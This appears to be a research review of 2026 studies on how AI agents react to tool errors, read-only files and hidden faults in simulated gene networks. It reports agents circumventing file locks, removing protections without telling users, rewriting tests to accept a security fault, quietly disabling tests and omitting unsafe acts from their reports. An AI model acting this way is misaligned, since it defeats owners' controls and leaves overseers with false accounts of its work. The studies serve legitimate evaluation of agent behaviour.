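In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) measured how different failures of the same tool call affect an agent's next action. They replayed 53 customer-service tasks from an online shop up to a call that looks up an order, then changed only what that call returned. In one version the call failed with an error. In the others it returned a complete record with either a false order status or a false payment ID. The shop's database stayed correct, so looking up the order again would have helped in every version. They then calculated how likely the model Qwen3-8B was to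 choose each of 17 possible next actions.

After the error, the probability of re-reading the shop's records rose in all 18 tasks where it had room to rise. Over that decision and later ones, the error changed the model's most likely action 28 times, 16 of them to re-reading. The false status changed it 15 times, nine of them to an action that alters the records and none to re-reading.

The false payment ID never changed the most likely action, but the measure covers only which tool the model would call, not the details it would fill in. The model could still have sent a refund to the wrong account, so the result doesn't show that it was robust to the false ID.

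The same remedy was available in each case, but the model moved towards it only when the failure was explicit. The model was responding to the failure's form, but much of that response could come from sensible reasoning about false information. The shop's rules make some actions depend on an order's status, so a model that believes the false status should choose a different action. In some tasks, though, the user had already described the order in a way that conflicted with the false status, so a more careful agent could have caught the error.

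The experiment followed a fixed script of actions, so it shows what the model was inclined to do at each step but not how a task would have ended. It also covers only one small model in one shop.

### ProbeAgent: does an error follow the agent into a new task?

The same comparison also works for an agent's own mistakes. Suppose an agent calculates a total from a spreadsheet and stops without saving the report the user asked for. It may tend to leave reports unsaved whenever it finishes a calculation, or something about that one task may have caused the mistake.

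*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated system for telling these apart. The system first proposes an explanation of the error, including the condition that triggers it. It then builds *sibling tasks*, which keep that condition but change details such as the subject, data or output format. For the missing report, a sibling might require the agent to query a database and save the result in a different kind of file. The same agent attempts the siblings, and a judging model assesses whether the error has recurred. If there are at least three siblings and the error recurs in at least two-thirds of them, ProbeAgent attributes it to the agent. If it recurs in none, ProbeAgent attributes it to the original task.

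Huang and colleagues ran this on 22 combinations of a model and the software around it. ProbeAgent generated 347 test environments from 14 benchmark tasks, collected 1,244 failures and wrote 536 descriptions of recurring or distinct errors. In one description, an agent hands a customer over to a human and treats the job as finished, leaving out the closing steps that the task requires.

Of 239 candidate explanations, 119 reached the sibling test, and 94 of those had at least three siblings, enough for an adequate test. Among these 94, the error met the standard for agent behaviour in 20 cases, recurred less often in 26 and never recurred in 48. About half of the explanations therefore failed to carry over once the surroundings changed.

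Chance could produce some of this result, so it does not prove that the agents' errors depend on surface details. ProbeAgent normally runs each sibling three times and counts an error as recurring if it appears even once. An error that occurs in one run in ten, whatever the task, would be absent from all nine sibling runs 39% of the time (0.9⁹), and ProbeAgent would then classify it as task-specific. The proposed explanation could also be wrong, in which case the siblings kept the wrong feature.

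Even when an error did recur, the test can't show that the suspected trigger matters, because every sibling contains it. An agent that forgets to save files in all kinds of tasks would also forget after calculations. To rule this out, ProbeAgent would need a second set of siblings without the trigger.

Two human annotators each compared 30 failures with the description ProbeAgent had assigned and with a similar description of another error, without knowing which was which. They accepted the assigned description in 90.0% of cases and rejected the other in 83.3%, so the descriptions are fairly accurate and specific. The annotators did not check whether the siblings preserved the cause or whether the errors recurred; language models judged both. Huang and colleagues also inspected 20 generated environments by hand and found that six had either a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format,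 so some of the 1,244 failures may have been reasonable work.

ProbeAgent is also not quite an obstacle-swap test, because it holds fixed a suspected tendency of the agent rather than a fact behind a block. But sibling tasks would suit such a test. If an agent gives up after "access denied" in a sales database, sibling tasks could be used to test whether it also gives up in a photo archive, both when there is another way to get the data and when there isn't.

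### Does sensitivity to form reveal a fixed repertoire?

The rate-limit trials of Xu and Wu look like strong evidence that the visible form of a failure changes what agents do. Repeating the call would have worked at once. The five models recovered in 59% of trials when the message was only "Operation failed," but in 5% when it truthfully stated that the service had reached its rate limit. An agent with stored responses to error messages might well retry after "failed" and stop after "rate limit".

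A search could produce the same result. The agents had no clock, and once they knew about a limit they could reasonably expect an immediate retry to fail. Recovery rose to 66% when Xu and Wu added advice to call another tool first, even though that tool was the wrong one. This result is also inconclusive, because the advice implies that the original call can work afterwards.

More capable models are not necessarily less sensitive to a failure's visible form. In the expired-login trials, the tool's instruction to run a terminal command lowered recovery by 18 points for GPT-5.5 and by 69 points for GPT-6 Astra, from 75% to 6%. Astra usually left the repair to the user. Xu and Wu suggest that the newest models give more weight to written instructions. If so, Astra may have mistaken the tool's text for instructions it had to obey, rather than reacting automatically to a phrase.

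Differences in information can't explain all such effects. Woo and colleagues kept the error text the same and changed where it appeared. In one version, it appeared in the tool's reply, as it normally does. In the other, they deleted the failed call and its reply and restated both in a note at the end of the user's request. The table shows how often two small models took the correct next action in each version.

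| Model and place of the error | Temporary fault: repeat the call | Bad value: correct the call | Access refused: stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, tool's reply | 0% | 2% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, note | 100% | 95% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tool's reply | 98% | 98% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, note | 100% | 92% | 0% |

When the error appeared in the tool's reply, Qwen almost always stopped and Llama almost always called a tool again, even though the three kinds of error had different texts and remedies. Moving the text out of the reply greatly changed Qwen's behaviour.

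In a later test, the much larger Llama-3.3-70B received a note with an explicit instruction to stop and tell the user when access was refused. The model stopped in 2% of trials when the note replaced the failed exchange, and in 100% when the same note followed the exchange as a new message. The model had no information about the fault that justified the difference.

This is good evidence that the form of the failure controlled the model's behaviour, but it doesn't prove a stored response. With the failed exchange gone, the conversation ends at the user's request, and the model may treat it as a job it hasn't started. Its behaviour would then be sensible but based on a mistaken reading of the situation. These are also open models with at most 70 billion parameters, some of them old, and a frontier model might handle the two versions alike.

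Insensitivity to form doesn't show that an agent is searching, either. Llama-3.1-8B called a tool after nearly every error, wherever the text appeared, so form had almost no effect on it, yet it clearly wasn't searching. Both swaps are needed to show that an agent has a fixed repertoire. Qwen3-8B's results come close to showing this, but Woo and colleagues never tested it on the same message with different causes.

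For the sales database, an experimenter could separate the effect of a failure's form from the effect of the information it gives. Some agents would first get a denial and others half the rows. Then every agent would get the same fact, such as a count showing that the full table has twice as many rows as the half-year result, so all of them would have evidence that they lacked data. If the agents that first got half the rows still reported the wrong total more often than those that got a denial, a lack of evidence could not explain the difference.

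## A read-only file, with and without a rule against editing it

When a database connection breaks, nobody has decided to keep the agent away from the data, so the agent does nothing wrong if it gets the same rows from a spreadsheet. A read-only file may be different. As with the sales report at the start, somebody may have locked it on purpose, or it may be read-only by mistake, perhaps because a backup program restored it with the wrong settings.

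Lim and Neo tested how agents respond to a read-only error in realistic coding work. They took 100 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, cut each one partway through, and had three models continue them. Another model, the auditor, wrote the user's messages and the output of the agent's commands. It discussed a small feature with the agent, asked the agent to build it, and then returned a read-only error when the agent tried to edit the one file that had to change.

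A judging model flagged a run if the agent tried to make the file writable or apply the change another way. Without a rule about read-only files, it flagged 87% to 94% of runs, depending on the agent's model. Lim and Neo then repeated the 100 sessions with a rule in the project's instructions against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. The share of flagged runs fell to zero for GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and to 13% for Kimi K3.

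These percentages include failed attempts, so fewer agents may have got past the lock. Most attempts were minor. On a scale from 1 to 10 for how far an agent exceeded what the user had authorized, each model averaged just under 1.8 without the rule. With the rule, Terra's and DeepSeek's averages fell, but Kimi K3's rose slightly, from 1.78 to 1.89, although it tried to get past the lock in far fewer runs. The rise is probably because breaking an explicit rule counts as much more serious under the scoring guide.

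### What the rule changes

The results fit two explanations. Terra and DeepSeek may have taken the lock for an accident, learned from the rule that it was deliberate, and then respected it. A simpler explanation is that the models follow explicit instructions and never consider why the file is read-only. The rule gives no reason for this particular lock, and it covers every read-only file, even one that a backup program locked by mistake.

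A short calculation shows why the results can't separate the two accounts. Suppose the agent believes with probability *q* that the lock is deliberate. Removing a deliberate lock does harm *V*, and stopping to ask the user costs *c*. The agent should ask when

*qV* > *c*.

Suppose *q* = 0.3, *V* = 20 and *c* = 10, where *c* might be this high because the user is away until tomorrow. The expected harm from editing is *qV* = 6, which is less than *c*, so the agent should edit. If the rule raises *q* to 0.95, the expected harm rises to 19, and the agent should ask. An agent that reasons only about the cause would therefore switch from editing to asking, just as an obedient agent would.

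In Lim and Neo's sessions, asking took a single message, because the auditor had instructions to answer questions as a user might. With *c* = 1, the agent should ask whenever *q* is above 0.05, and an error message alone can hardly make an agent that sure the lock was an accident. This counts against the models whatever they believed about the lock. But *V* may also have been small, since programmers can easily undo an edit in these projects and the user had just asked for this one. If *V* is 2, the agent should ask only when *q* is above 0.5.

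The test also had no hidden fact for the agent to discover. The auditor's instructions specified a read-only error but not who had locked the file or why, so when an agent inspected the file, the auditor had to make up what the agent found. Kimi K3 speculated that the lock might be part of a test. The judge's instructions made no exception for locks that looked accidental. If an agent honestly mistook the lock for an accident, the judge could rate the attempt as less serious, but the run still counted towards the 87% to 94%.

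Separating obedience from inference would require adding versions in which the cause and the instructions don't change together. Lim and Neo ran the first two versions below.

| What the agent can learn besides the error | Right remedy | An agent that only obeys rules | An agent that responds to the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ask, if asking is easy | Edits | Asks or edits, depending on the odds |
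| A rule against editing read-only files | Ask | Asks | Asks |
| A note that a backup locked the file by mistake | Repair and edit | Edits | Edits |
| A note that a colleague locked the file until an audit ends | Ask | Edits | Asks |
| A log entry, if it looks, showing the backup's mistake | Repair and edit | Edits | Looks, then edits |
| A log entry, if it looks, showing the colleague's lock | Ask | Edits | Looks, then asks |

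The note about the colleague is the most useful addition because it gives a reason without an order. The note about the backup controls for the possibility that any mention of read-only files makes a model more careful. An agent that stopped there too would be reacting to the topic rather than the cause. The two log entries form a true symptom-fixed swap.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports a small test like this on older models. GPT-4o withdrew from a server with a notice against automated access in all five trials, but in only one of five when its instructions stated that the owner had authorized the work.

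*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the versions with a log entry. Its benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated services, and the two tasks in a pair differ in one detail that makes the requested action right in one and wrong in the other. In 97 pairs, the agent can discover that detail only by using its tools. In one task, for example, the user asks for a briefing on the approved 2024 draft of a policy, but a registry lists the approved version as 2025. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair entirely right. The best of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of all pairs.

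Some of these agents cancelled a flight before finding that they couldn't book the replacement, and only then told the user that the request was impossible. An agent with a locked file would make the same mistake if it edited the file before reading the log. But most of the decisive details in *AgentAbstain* are gaps, contradictions or risks rather than another person's decisions, so the benchmark gives little evidence about whether agents respect such decisions.

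### Different wordings for the same lock

Lim and Neo took the idea of a locked file from *Door's Locked, Try the Window* (Agrawal, Gil and Scheurer, 2026), which used a real lock that the agents could not remove. *Door's Locked* introduced CircumEval, eight tasks in FastAPI, a widely used framework for building web services. In five *source-locked* tasks, the file with the bug is read-only, and the user asks the agent to make the failing tests pass. In three *test-locked* tasks, the agent can fix the bug, but a read-only test then fails because it requires the faulty behaviour. Neither kind of task has a permitted way to make the tests pass, so the agent should report the locked file.

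Agrawal and colleagues counted a run as circumvention only if the agent used a workaround and the test passed at the end. In the source-locked tasks, nearly every agent first tried to unlock the file and failed. Most then put a correct fix somewhere the lock did not cover. A smaller number changed a test so the faulty code would pass.

Agrawal and colleagues kept the lock and the bug the same and changed the request. The table gives circumvention rates for the source-locked tasks. The rates for the pasted log and for the ban on workarounds combine the published counts for the five tasks.

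| User's request | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request to fix the bug | 100% | 89% | 99% |
| Pasted error log and "can you fix this?" | 98% | 94% | 10% |
| Plain request and "Don't edit read only files" | 100% | 100% | 46% |
| Plain request and a ban on gaining access and creating workarounds | 24% | 22% | 94% |
| Plain request and an instruction to stop and report | 0% | 0% | 0% |

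GPT-5.4's fall from 99% to 10% is the strangest result here. A pasted error log contains no more information about the lock than an ordinary request, so a change in the model's view of the cause can't easily explain the fall. Switching between the two kinds of prompt barely affected the Claude models. GPT-5.4's behaviour also varied widely between tasks. In a second codebase, it circumvented the lock in 19 of 20 runs of one task and in none of the 60 runs of the other three.

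The instruction not to edit read-only files did nothing to restrain the Claude models. In many transcripts, the agent takes the instruction literally. It doesn't edit the locked file, but concludes that it may apply a fix elsewhere. The ban on workarounds was ambiguous, since it can be read as forbidding the agent only from doing two things together. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that some agents took it as permission to do one of them.

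Only an explicit instruction to stop and report brought circumvention to zero for every model. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that stopping then becomes part of the task and no longer looks like failure. Results from the test-locked tasks fit this explanation. Agents in those tasks could at least fix the bug, and on the plain request they circumvented the lock less often, in 40% of runs for Opus, 66% for Sonnet and 94% for GPT-5.4. If this explanation is right, Lim and Neo's rule may also have worked by giving the agents an acceptable way to finish without the edit, regardless of how they interpreted the lock.

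The two studies still differ on how well a simple prohibition works. Lim and Neo's rule prohibited permission changes as well as edits, and it appeared in the project's instructions instead of the user's message. Their study also tested different, mostly newer models. Any of these differences could explain the better result, and no experiment has varied them one at a time.

### Recognizing a lock and respecting it

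In one of Lim and Neo's runs without the rule, Terra tried to restore its permission to write to the file, but the system blocked the change. Terra inspected the file and found a second protection, which also prevented changes to the permission. It removed that protection, edited the file and kept working for about sixty messages without telling the user it had unlocked anything. Lim and Neo say the model correctly identified a deliberate protection and went ahead anyway.

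The transcript supports a slightly weaker claim. Terra named the protection and explained why it had blocked the first attempt, but in the published excerpts Terra never wrote that anyone had set the protection on purpose. It presented each step as an ordinary repair. An agent can know which mechanism is blocking it without having considered what the mechanism is for.

A run by Kimi K3 is clearer, because the rule was in place. The agent called the rule a hard constraint and then wrote, "I'm told not to modify it, I need to work around it." It then tried several workarounds. More information about the lock would not have helped, since the agent already knew it was not allowed to change the file. Not all 13 of Kimi K3's flagged runs were like this. In another run that the judge flagged, the agent changed the permission by reflex, reread the rule, left the file alone and put the new code in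 a file it was allowed to edit.

A bypass rate on its own therefore can't show what is wrong with an agent. Let *k* be the probability that the agent recognizes a deliberate lock as deliberate. Its overall bypass rate is

*b* = (1 − *k*) × *b*₀ + *k* × *b*₁,

where *b*₀ is its rate when it doesn't recognize the lock and *b*₁ its rate when it does. A rate of 40% could come from an agent that recognizes 60% of deliberate locks, respects all of those and removes the rest. It could equally come from an agent that recognizes every lock and ignores 40% of them. Clearer notices would fix the first agent and do nothing for the second.

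To estimate *k*, an experimenter has to ask the agent what it thinks the lock is for, preferably in a separate copy of the conversation so that the question doesn't influence what the agent does. *SEAM* (2026) describes a similar comparison with agents that operate web pages for a user, in tasks where a recorded fact about a person makes the final confirmation harmful. The agents carried out 18% to 51% of the harms. In 81% to 89% of those cases, when asked about the same pages, the same agent had answered that the action should stop.

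An agent that answers a direct question correctly may not have had the answer in mind while it was working. In 98.8% of harmful runs without extended reasoning, the agents in *SEAM* never mentioned the relevant fact. They had read it but had not connected it with the action. With reasoning switched on, they made the connection and confirmed anyway, and only this second pattern is a failure to respect a known cause.

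Asking the model afterwards gives even weaker evidence. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests agents under pressure to meet performance targets and later has each model judge its own runs. GPT-5.5 misbehaved in 17 runs and judged 14 of them unethical, while Claude Opus 4.7 misbehaved in none. But a model reviewing a finished run can see where it led, which it could not see at the time.

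Leaving a locked file alone isn't always the better outcome either. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 had repaired ten outdated tests and kept a note to fix the test in such cases and leave the read-only code untouched. It then encountered a correct test that was failing because the read-only code had a security fault that let unknown users delete things. With the note, the agent rewrote the test to accept the fault in both runs, even though it described the fault as a real security problem. Without the note, it didn't do so in either run, and in the published transcript it tried to unlock the code, failed, and reported the fault.

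This example is a clear symptom-fixed swap, but with only two runs of each kind, it is just an illustration. A failing test and a read-only code file had the same cause ten times and then a different one. The note made the agent repeat the old remedy even after it had recognized the new cause. Lim and Neo's judge would have flagged the agent that tried to unlock the code file, although that agent left the project in a better state than the one that left it locked.

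Agents also act against their own stated judgment in ordinary use. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examines 8,600 real coding sessions. In some, agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests, then quietly disabled them. Severe cases of evading oversight occurred in about 2% of sessions. That figure is not comparable with the rates in the locked-file tests, where every agent meets a lock that blocks the user's request.

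### When restoring access counts as success

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* scores much the same act in the opposite way. Its main experiment did not let agents change the permissions of a file they couldn't read, but a further experiment on the same 24 tasks did. DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 0% to 4.2%. The paper treats repairing a broken environment as a skill that only the stronger model had.

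Each scoring method is reasonable if its assumption about whether anyone meant to lock the file is correct. But apart from Lim and Neo's added rule, neither study gave its agents evidence for either assumption. An agent that always restores access would do very well in one test and very badly in the other. The DeepSeek results fit that description, since DeepSeek V4 Pro tried to get past the lock in at least 87% of Lim and Neo's runs without the rule. The comparison is only suggestive, because the files, tasks and model versions differ. A proper swap test would put the same model in both situations and let it find out who had changed the permission.

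Llama-3.1-8B's 4.2% measures correct answers, not attempts to restore access, so it doesn't show that the model left the permission alone. The model answered correctly in only 19% of runs across all the faults in the main experiment. It may have tried to change the permission and failed, or succeeded and then made a mistake later in the task.

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) examined how agents respond to accidental errors. They paired each of seven error scenarios with a version of the same task in which nothing went wrong. The errors included a missing file, a rate limit, a file the agent had no permission to read, and a protected file that required administrator rights. Of 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (64.9%) contained at least one act that a judging model rated as unsafe at medium or high severity. The judge found only one such act among 406 successful runs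 without an error, which indicates that the errors triggered the behaviour.

The pairs compare an error with no error, so they don't show whether agents distinguish accidents from decisions. The 64.9% also depends on a broad definition of unsafe behaviour. Jha and colleagues count specific advice to the user on how to loosen a file's protection as unsafe, and they recorded advice of this general kind 42 times in 72 runs in which GPT-5 lacked permission to read a file. Lim and Neo, by contrast, instructed their judge to treat an agent as behaving well if it gives the user the necessary commands and lets the user decide.

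It is also debatable whether an agent exceeds its authority by using administrator rights it already has. In the scenarios with an unreadable or protected file, the user had asked for the file's contents, and someone had set up the system so that the agent could use those rights without a password. That could be an oversight or an invitation to use them. GPT-5's behaviour depended heavily on the agent framework it ran in. In 18 runs per framework where it lacked permission to read the file, Jha and colleagues recorded one attempt to use higher privileges with each of two frameworks, six with a third and 14 with a fourth. The model, error and cause were the same in all four.

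Agents mentioned only about half of the medium- and high-severity acts in their final reports, and they left out 41% even of the acts that succeeded. If an agent unlocks a file and doesn't report it, the owner goes on believing that the file is protected. An agent that can't tell whether a lock is an accident, and can't reach anyone to ask, can still report what it changed so the owner can put the lock back.

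## Hidden faults in simulated gene networks

An agent can unlock a file and save its work without knowing why the file was locked. Gogleva and colleagues studied this kind of success in simulated gene networks, where an agent can repair a network after blaming the wrong gene. Because they built the networks, they could calculate the result of every possible experiment, including those no agent ran.

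The networks come from an environment described in *LUCA* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026). Each network has 20 genes, three outside signals and three observable traits. Every gene has an activity between 0 and 1. The simulation adds up the influences on a gene from other genes and from active signals, then uses an S-shaped curve to convert the total into the gene's new activity. It repeats this until the activities settle, and their final values determine the traits. The wiring is random and the names are invented, such as "G012" for a gene or "stress-index" for a trait, so an agent can't use knowledge of real biology to work out what a particular gene does.

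A fault holds one gene permanently high or low, or leaves one signal permanently on, and pushes at least one trait out of its healthy range. The agent sees the traits and their healthy ranges, but not the wiring or the genes' activities. It can silence a gene (set its activity to zero), dampen it, boost it to the maximum, or switch on a signal, and then see how the traits respond. It can run 31 experiments, enough to test every gene once with a few left over.

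The agent then names the faulty gene or signal and the type of fault. It must give this answer before trying a repair and can't change it later. If repairs came first, the agent could try them until one worked and then name whichever gene it had just changed.

Seven models each worked on the same 60 networks, 20 at each of three difficulty levels, for 420 sessions in total. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen 3.5. All are older than the frontier models in Li's timeout experiments, and newer ones might do better. In a note from November 2026, Gogleva and colleagues warn that later fixes to the environment may change some of the numbers.

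### Repairs that follow a wrong diagnosis

Every model repaired networks more often than it diagnosed them. The table gives average scores on the 20 medium-difficulty networks, where naming the right gene but the wrong type of fault earned half credit for diagnosis.

| Agent | Diagnosis | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 65% |
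| Qwen 3.5 | 20% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 10% |
| A script that silences each gene once | 10% | 70% |
| No intervention | – | 15% |

Some gap between repair and diagnosis was to be expected, because only one of the 43 possible faults (20 genes that can stick high or low, and three signals) is the right answer, while several interventions may bring the traits back to normal. The size of the gap therefore doesn't measure how little an agent understood. But Opus must have made at least nine of its 20 repairs, and Sonnet at least 13, after a diagnosis that was wrong or only half right. The script did better at repair than three of the models, so repair in this environment evidently takes little understanding.

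The last row is a useful control. In three of the 20 networks, the abnormal trait was so close to its healthy range that noise alone could move it into that range. An earlier version of the scoring gave much more credit for doing nothing, because it also counted traits that had been healthy all along. An agent that changed nothing scored two-thirds on a network with one abnormal trait. A reviewer noticed the error, and Gogleva and colleagues recalculated every repair score.

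### One repair for two different faults

In one session, Opus worked on an easy network with a single abnormal trait. It silenced the genes in groups of five, found that two of the four groups shifted the trait, and then tested genes one at a time. After 21 experiments, it concluded that G012 was stuck high. It then silenced G012, and every trait returned to its healthy range, but the actual fault was that G018 was stuck low.

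In an invented example, G018 normally suppresses G012, and the trait equals 0.4 + 0.5 × the activity of G012. In the healthy network, G012's activity is 0.2 and the trait is 0.5, the middle of a healthy range from 0.35 to 0.65. If G018 sticks at zero, G012's activity rises to 0.8, and so does the trait. The trait also rises to 0.8 if G012 itself sticks at 0.8.

| Action | Trait if G018 is stuck low | Trait if G012 is stuck high |
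|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Silence G012 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Silence G018 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Boost G018 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Silencing G012 is a good repair, but it gives the same result for both faults and so does not distinguish between them. Boosting G018 does distinguish between them. The agent needs a discriminating probe here, as it does after a timeout, because the initial readings are identical.

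The same remedy works for both of these faults, so they would make a poor symptom-fixed swap if the experimenter recorded only the remedy. To tell whether the agent knew which fault it was treating, the experimenter needs the diagnosis that the agent submits beforehand.

### Did the agents have what they needed?

Gogleva and colleagues first considered whether the agents had run too few experiments. Opus averaged 24.1 per session and tested every gene, while GPT-4o averaged 7.4 and tested about a quarter of the genes. Models that explored more tended to diagnose better, but this pattern disappeared within each model. Sessions with more experiments than the model's median ended in a correct diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 29% for sessions with fewer. However, an agent may run more experiments because a network is hard for it to diagnose, which could hide a real benefit from exploring.

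The next possible explanation was missing evidence. For each network, they simulated every possible fault and kept those whose initial readings were within 0.10 of the true fault's on each trait. They then simulated every available experiment under each of these rival faults. An experiment counted as discriminating if the true fault and a rival produced results more than 0.10 apart on at least one trait.

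| Type of network | Number | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous: only the true fault fits the initial readings | 14 | 31% |
| Resolvable: rivals fit at first, but experiments can rule them all out | 39 | 30% |
| Unresolvable: no experiment can rule out at least one rival | 7 | 12% |

In 24 of the 39 resolvable networks, a single experiment would have ruled out every rival explanation. Gogleva and colleagues conclude that the agents could have identified the cause in 53 of the 60 networks, and that missing evidence can't explain the poor diagnoses.

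This is too strong, because the simulation uses the wiring and the agents didn't know it. Someone who knew the wiring could diagnose an unambiguous network from its initial readings, without running any experiments. An agent has to work out how the genes affect the traits while it looks for the fault, and the *LUCA* paper acknowledges that several wirings can fit the same results. All the networks were therefore ambiguous to the agents, which would explain why they did no better on the unambiguous networks than on the resolvable ones.

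Faults in the signals give cleaner evidence, because the test for them doesn't require knowing the wiring. If a signal is already permanently on, switching it on should change nothing. Eight networks had such a fault, and in 36 of the 56 sessions on them the agent ran this test before giving its diagnosis. Yet Gogleva and colleagues report that none of the 56 sessions ended with a fully correct diagnosis, and only one earned half credit. An unchanged reading doesn't prove the fault, since the signal could simply have little influence on the traits. But the agents had reason to consider the fault, because the prompt listed a permanently active signal as one of the three possible types.

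### Evidence the agents saw and didn't use

The remaining explanation is that the agents had useful evidence and failed to use it. Gogleva and colleagues examined the 43 networks with at least one rival that an experiment could rule out (the 39 resolvable networks and four of the unresolvable ones). The agents chose experiments that could separate the true fault from a rival 24.1% of the time, compared with 19.2% for random choices from the same options, so they had only a slight preference for such experiments.

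In 91% of sessions, the agent ran at least one discriminating experiment before the diagnosis. Random choices would do about as well. If 19.2% of the options are discriminating, ten random experiments include at least one about 88% of the time (1 − 0.808¹⁰).

The agents diagnosed the fault correctly in only 30% of the sessions with discriminating evidence, meaning a result that separated the true fault from at least one rival. This evidence was seldom hard to isolate, since changing a single gene or signal produced it in 97% of these sessions. It also came early enough to use, as the agents ran a median of 16 more experiments after first seeing it. These figures still overstate the evidence the agents had, because the results may not have ruled out the rival the agent settled on.

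One of the published sessions shows how fine the distinction can be. The agent tested gene G008 in three ways, and each time the trait came out closer to what the true fault predicted than to what a fault in G008 predicted. Fourteen experiments later, it blamed G008 anyway, and its repair worked. But by the 0.10 standard, none of its single-gene experiments before the diagnosis was decisive. The decisive one came after the agent could no longer change its answer, when a trait measured 0.60 and a fault in G008 would have produced 0.79.

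Agents diagnosed the fault in 71% of the sessions where they had pushed the faulty gene or signal both up and down. They did so in 4% of the sessions where they had pushed it in only one direction, and in none of the 108 sessions where they had never touched it.

A plausible reason is that a gene stuck low should hardly respond to silencing but should respond to a boost. In the invented example, silencing G018 does nothing and boosting it restores the trait. G012, which only passes the effect on, responds in both directions, because a boost can still raise it from 0.8 to 1. An agent could notice this contrast without knowing how the genes are connected. But as Gogleva and colleagues point out, an agent that already suspects the right gene will also test it more thoroughly, so the tests may result from good diagnosis rather than cause it. An experimenter could find out by adding the missing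 test of the faulty gene to the record in a random half of sessions.

### The same records with less and less help

To find where the reasoning failed, Gogleva and colleagues took the record of one real session for each of the 43 networks, cut it off just before the diagnosis, and gave the same records to all seven models. Opus had produced 42 of these records. The researchers varied how much help the models got, and the table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the models. The first row uses 69 single results instead of whole records.

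| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One decisive result, two possible faults and the result each predicts | 97–100% |
| The whole record, two possible faults and the results each predicts | 88–100% |
| The whole record and two possible faults | 51–74% |
| The whole record only | 37–77% |
| Nothing (the model ran its own investigation) | 9–58% |

The models could find the decisive result among about 22 experiments when they were given the predictions for each fault. Every model did much worse when it had to work out the predictions itself. Gogleva and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to this step, since a model needs the predictions to tell which fault a result supports.

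The scores in the third row are worse than they look, because picking one of two faults at random gives 50% and the models declined to choose only once in 301 answers. Each score covers 43 questions, and at that sample size five of the seven are statistically compatible with guessing. The open question in the fourth row has between 33 and 43 possible answers, depending on the network's difficulty, so those scores are better than they look: a random guess would be right about 2% to 3% of the time.

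Qwen 3.5 named the right fault in 77% of records when it had to find it unaided, but in only 53% when it had to choose between two. This is strange, because a model that can find the answer among about 40 faults should be able to pick it out of two. The records must contain enough evidence for many correct diagnoses, and Qwen must be able to use it, so an inability to reason about the network can't fully explain its poor result with two options. The limit on answer length may have contributed. The models had 1,024 tokens, a few hundred words, and an invitation to reason "briefly", which leaves little room to predict some 22 experiments under two faults.

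The last row partly supports the first explanation. GPT-4o diagnosed 9% of these networks from its own experiments and 37% from the supplied records, and Qwen rose from 26% to 77%. Opus, for which the supplied records were mostly its own, stayed at 58%. The weaker models had evidently collected poorer evidence, though simply running more experiments would not have fixed this.

Models also treated uninformative results as evidence. When the two faults would produce almost the same result, with any difference well within the noise, the correct answer was that the result did not distinguish between them. The models gave that answer in only 30% to 53% of cases, and otherwise usually chose the fault whose predicted result was numerically closer. In a real investigation, this habit could lead an agent to drop a correct suspicion after an uninformative experiment.

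In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) found a related problem in newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5. They asked questions about single-cell data, such as which cell type uses a certain gene most, and edited the data to change the correct answer. The Claude agents answered 95% of the original questions correctly but followed the edited data in only 61% of runs. On ten questions about genes, replacing the gene names with codes raised that share from 58% to 93%. The models' prior knowledge of the genes had apparently competed with the data. LUCA's invented names rule out this interference, so newer models might well use evidence better there, although Zhang and Li's questions require much less inference than finding a hidden fault.

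### A search can succeed without finding the cause

A goal-sensitive search would judge a repair *r* by its chance of success:

P(success | *r*) = Σ P(fault) × P(success | *r*, fault),

where the sum runs over all the faults the agent thinks possible. In the invented example, silencing G012 works for both faults, so its chance of success is 100% whatever the agent believes about the cause. A probe can't improve on that. By the rule for checking after a timeout, an agent that wants only a healthy trait should skip the probe and make the repair.

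The study's prompt listed diagnosis as the agents' first goal, ahead of repair, so their instructions do not excuse their wrong diagnoses. But their repairs alone could not have shown whether they had looked for the cause.

*Hierarchical Action Control*, a paper on habits in animals and people, calls an action goal-directed if it passes both standard tests, contingency degradation and outcome devaluation. Neither test checks whether the agent has identified what caused the problem. An agent that silences G012 because it has seen the trait recover afterward, and would stop if the trait no longer responded, would pass the contingency degradation test without knowing that G018 is at fault.

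In a symptom-fixed swap, where the cause of the block changes but its symptoms don't, a searching agent should change its remedy only if no single remedy works well enough for both causes. Keeping the same remedy therefore doesn't prove that the agent has a fixed repertoire.

In gene networks, too, models are unlikely to have a stored response to a particular gene, because the names and wiring are new each time. In *LUCA*, Gogleva and colleagues swapped activation and inhibition throughout 20 networks. Six of the seven models predicted the results of new interventions about as well as before, and GPT-4o did slightly better. The models were therefore probably not relying on expectations from real biology, at least when predicting results in healthy networks.

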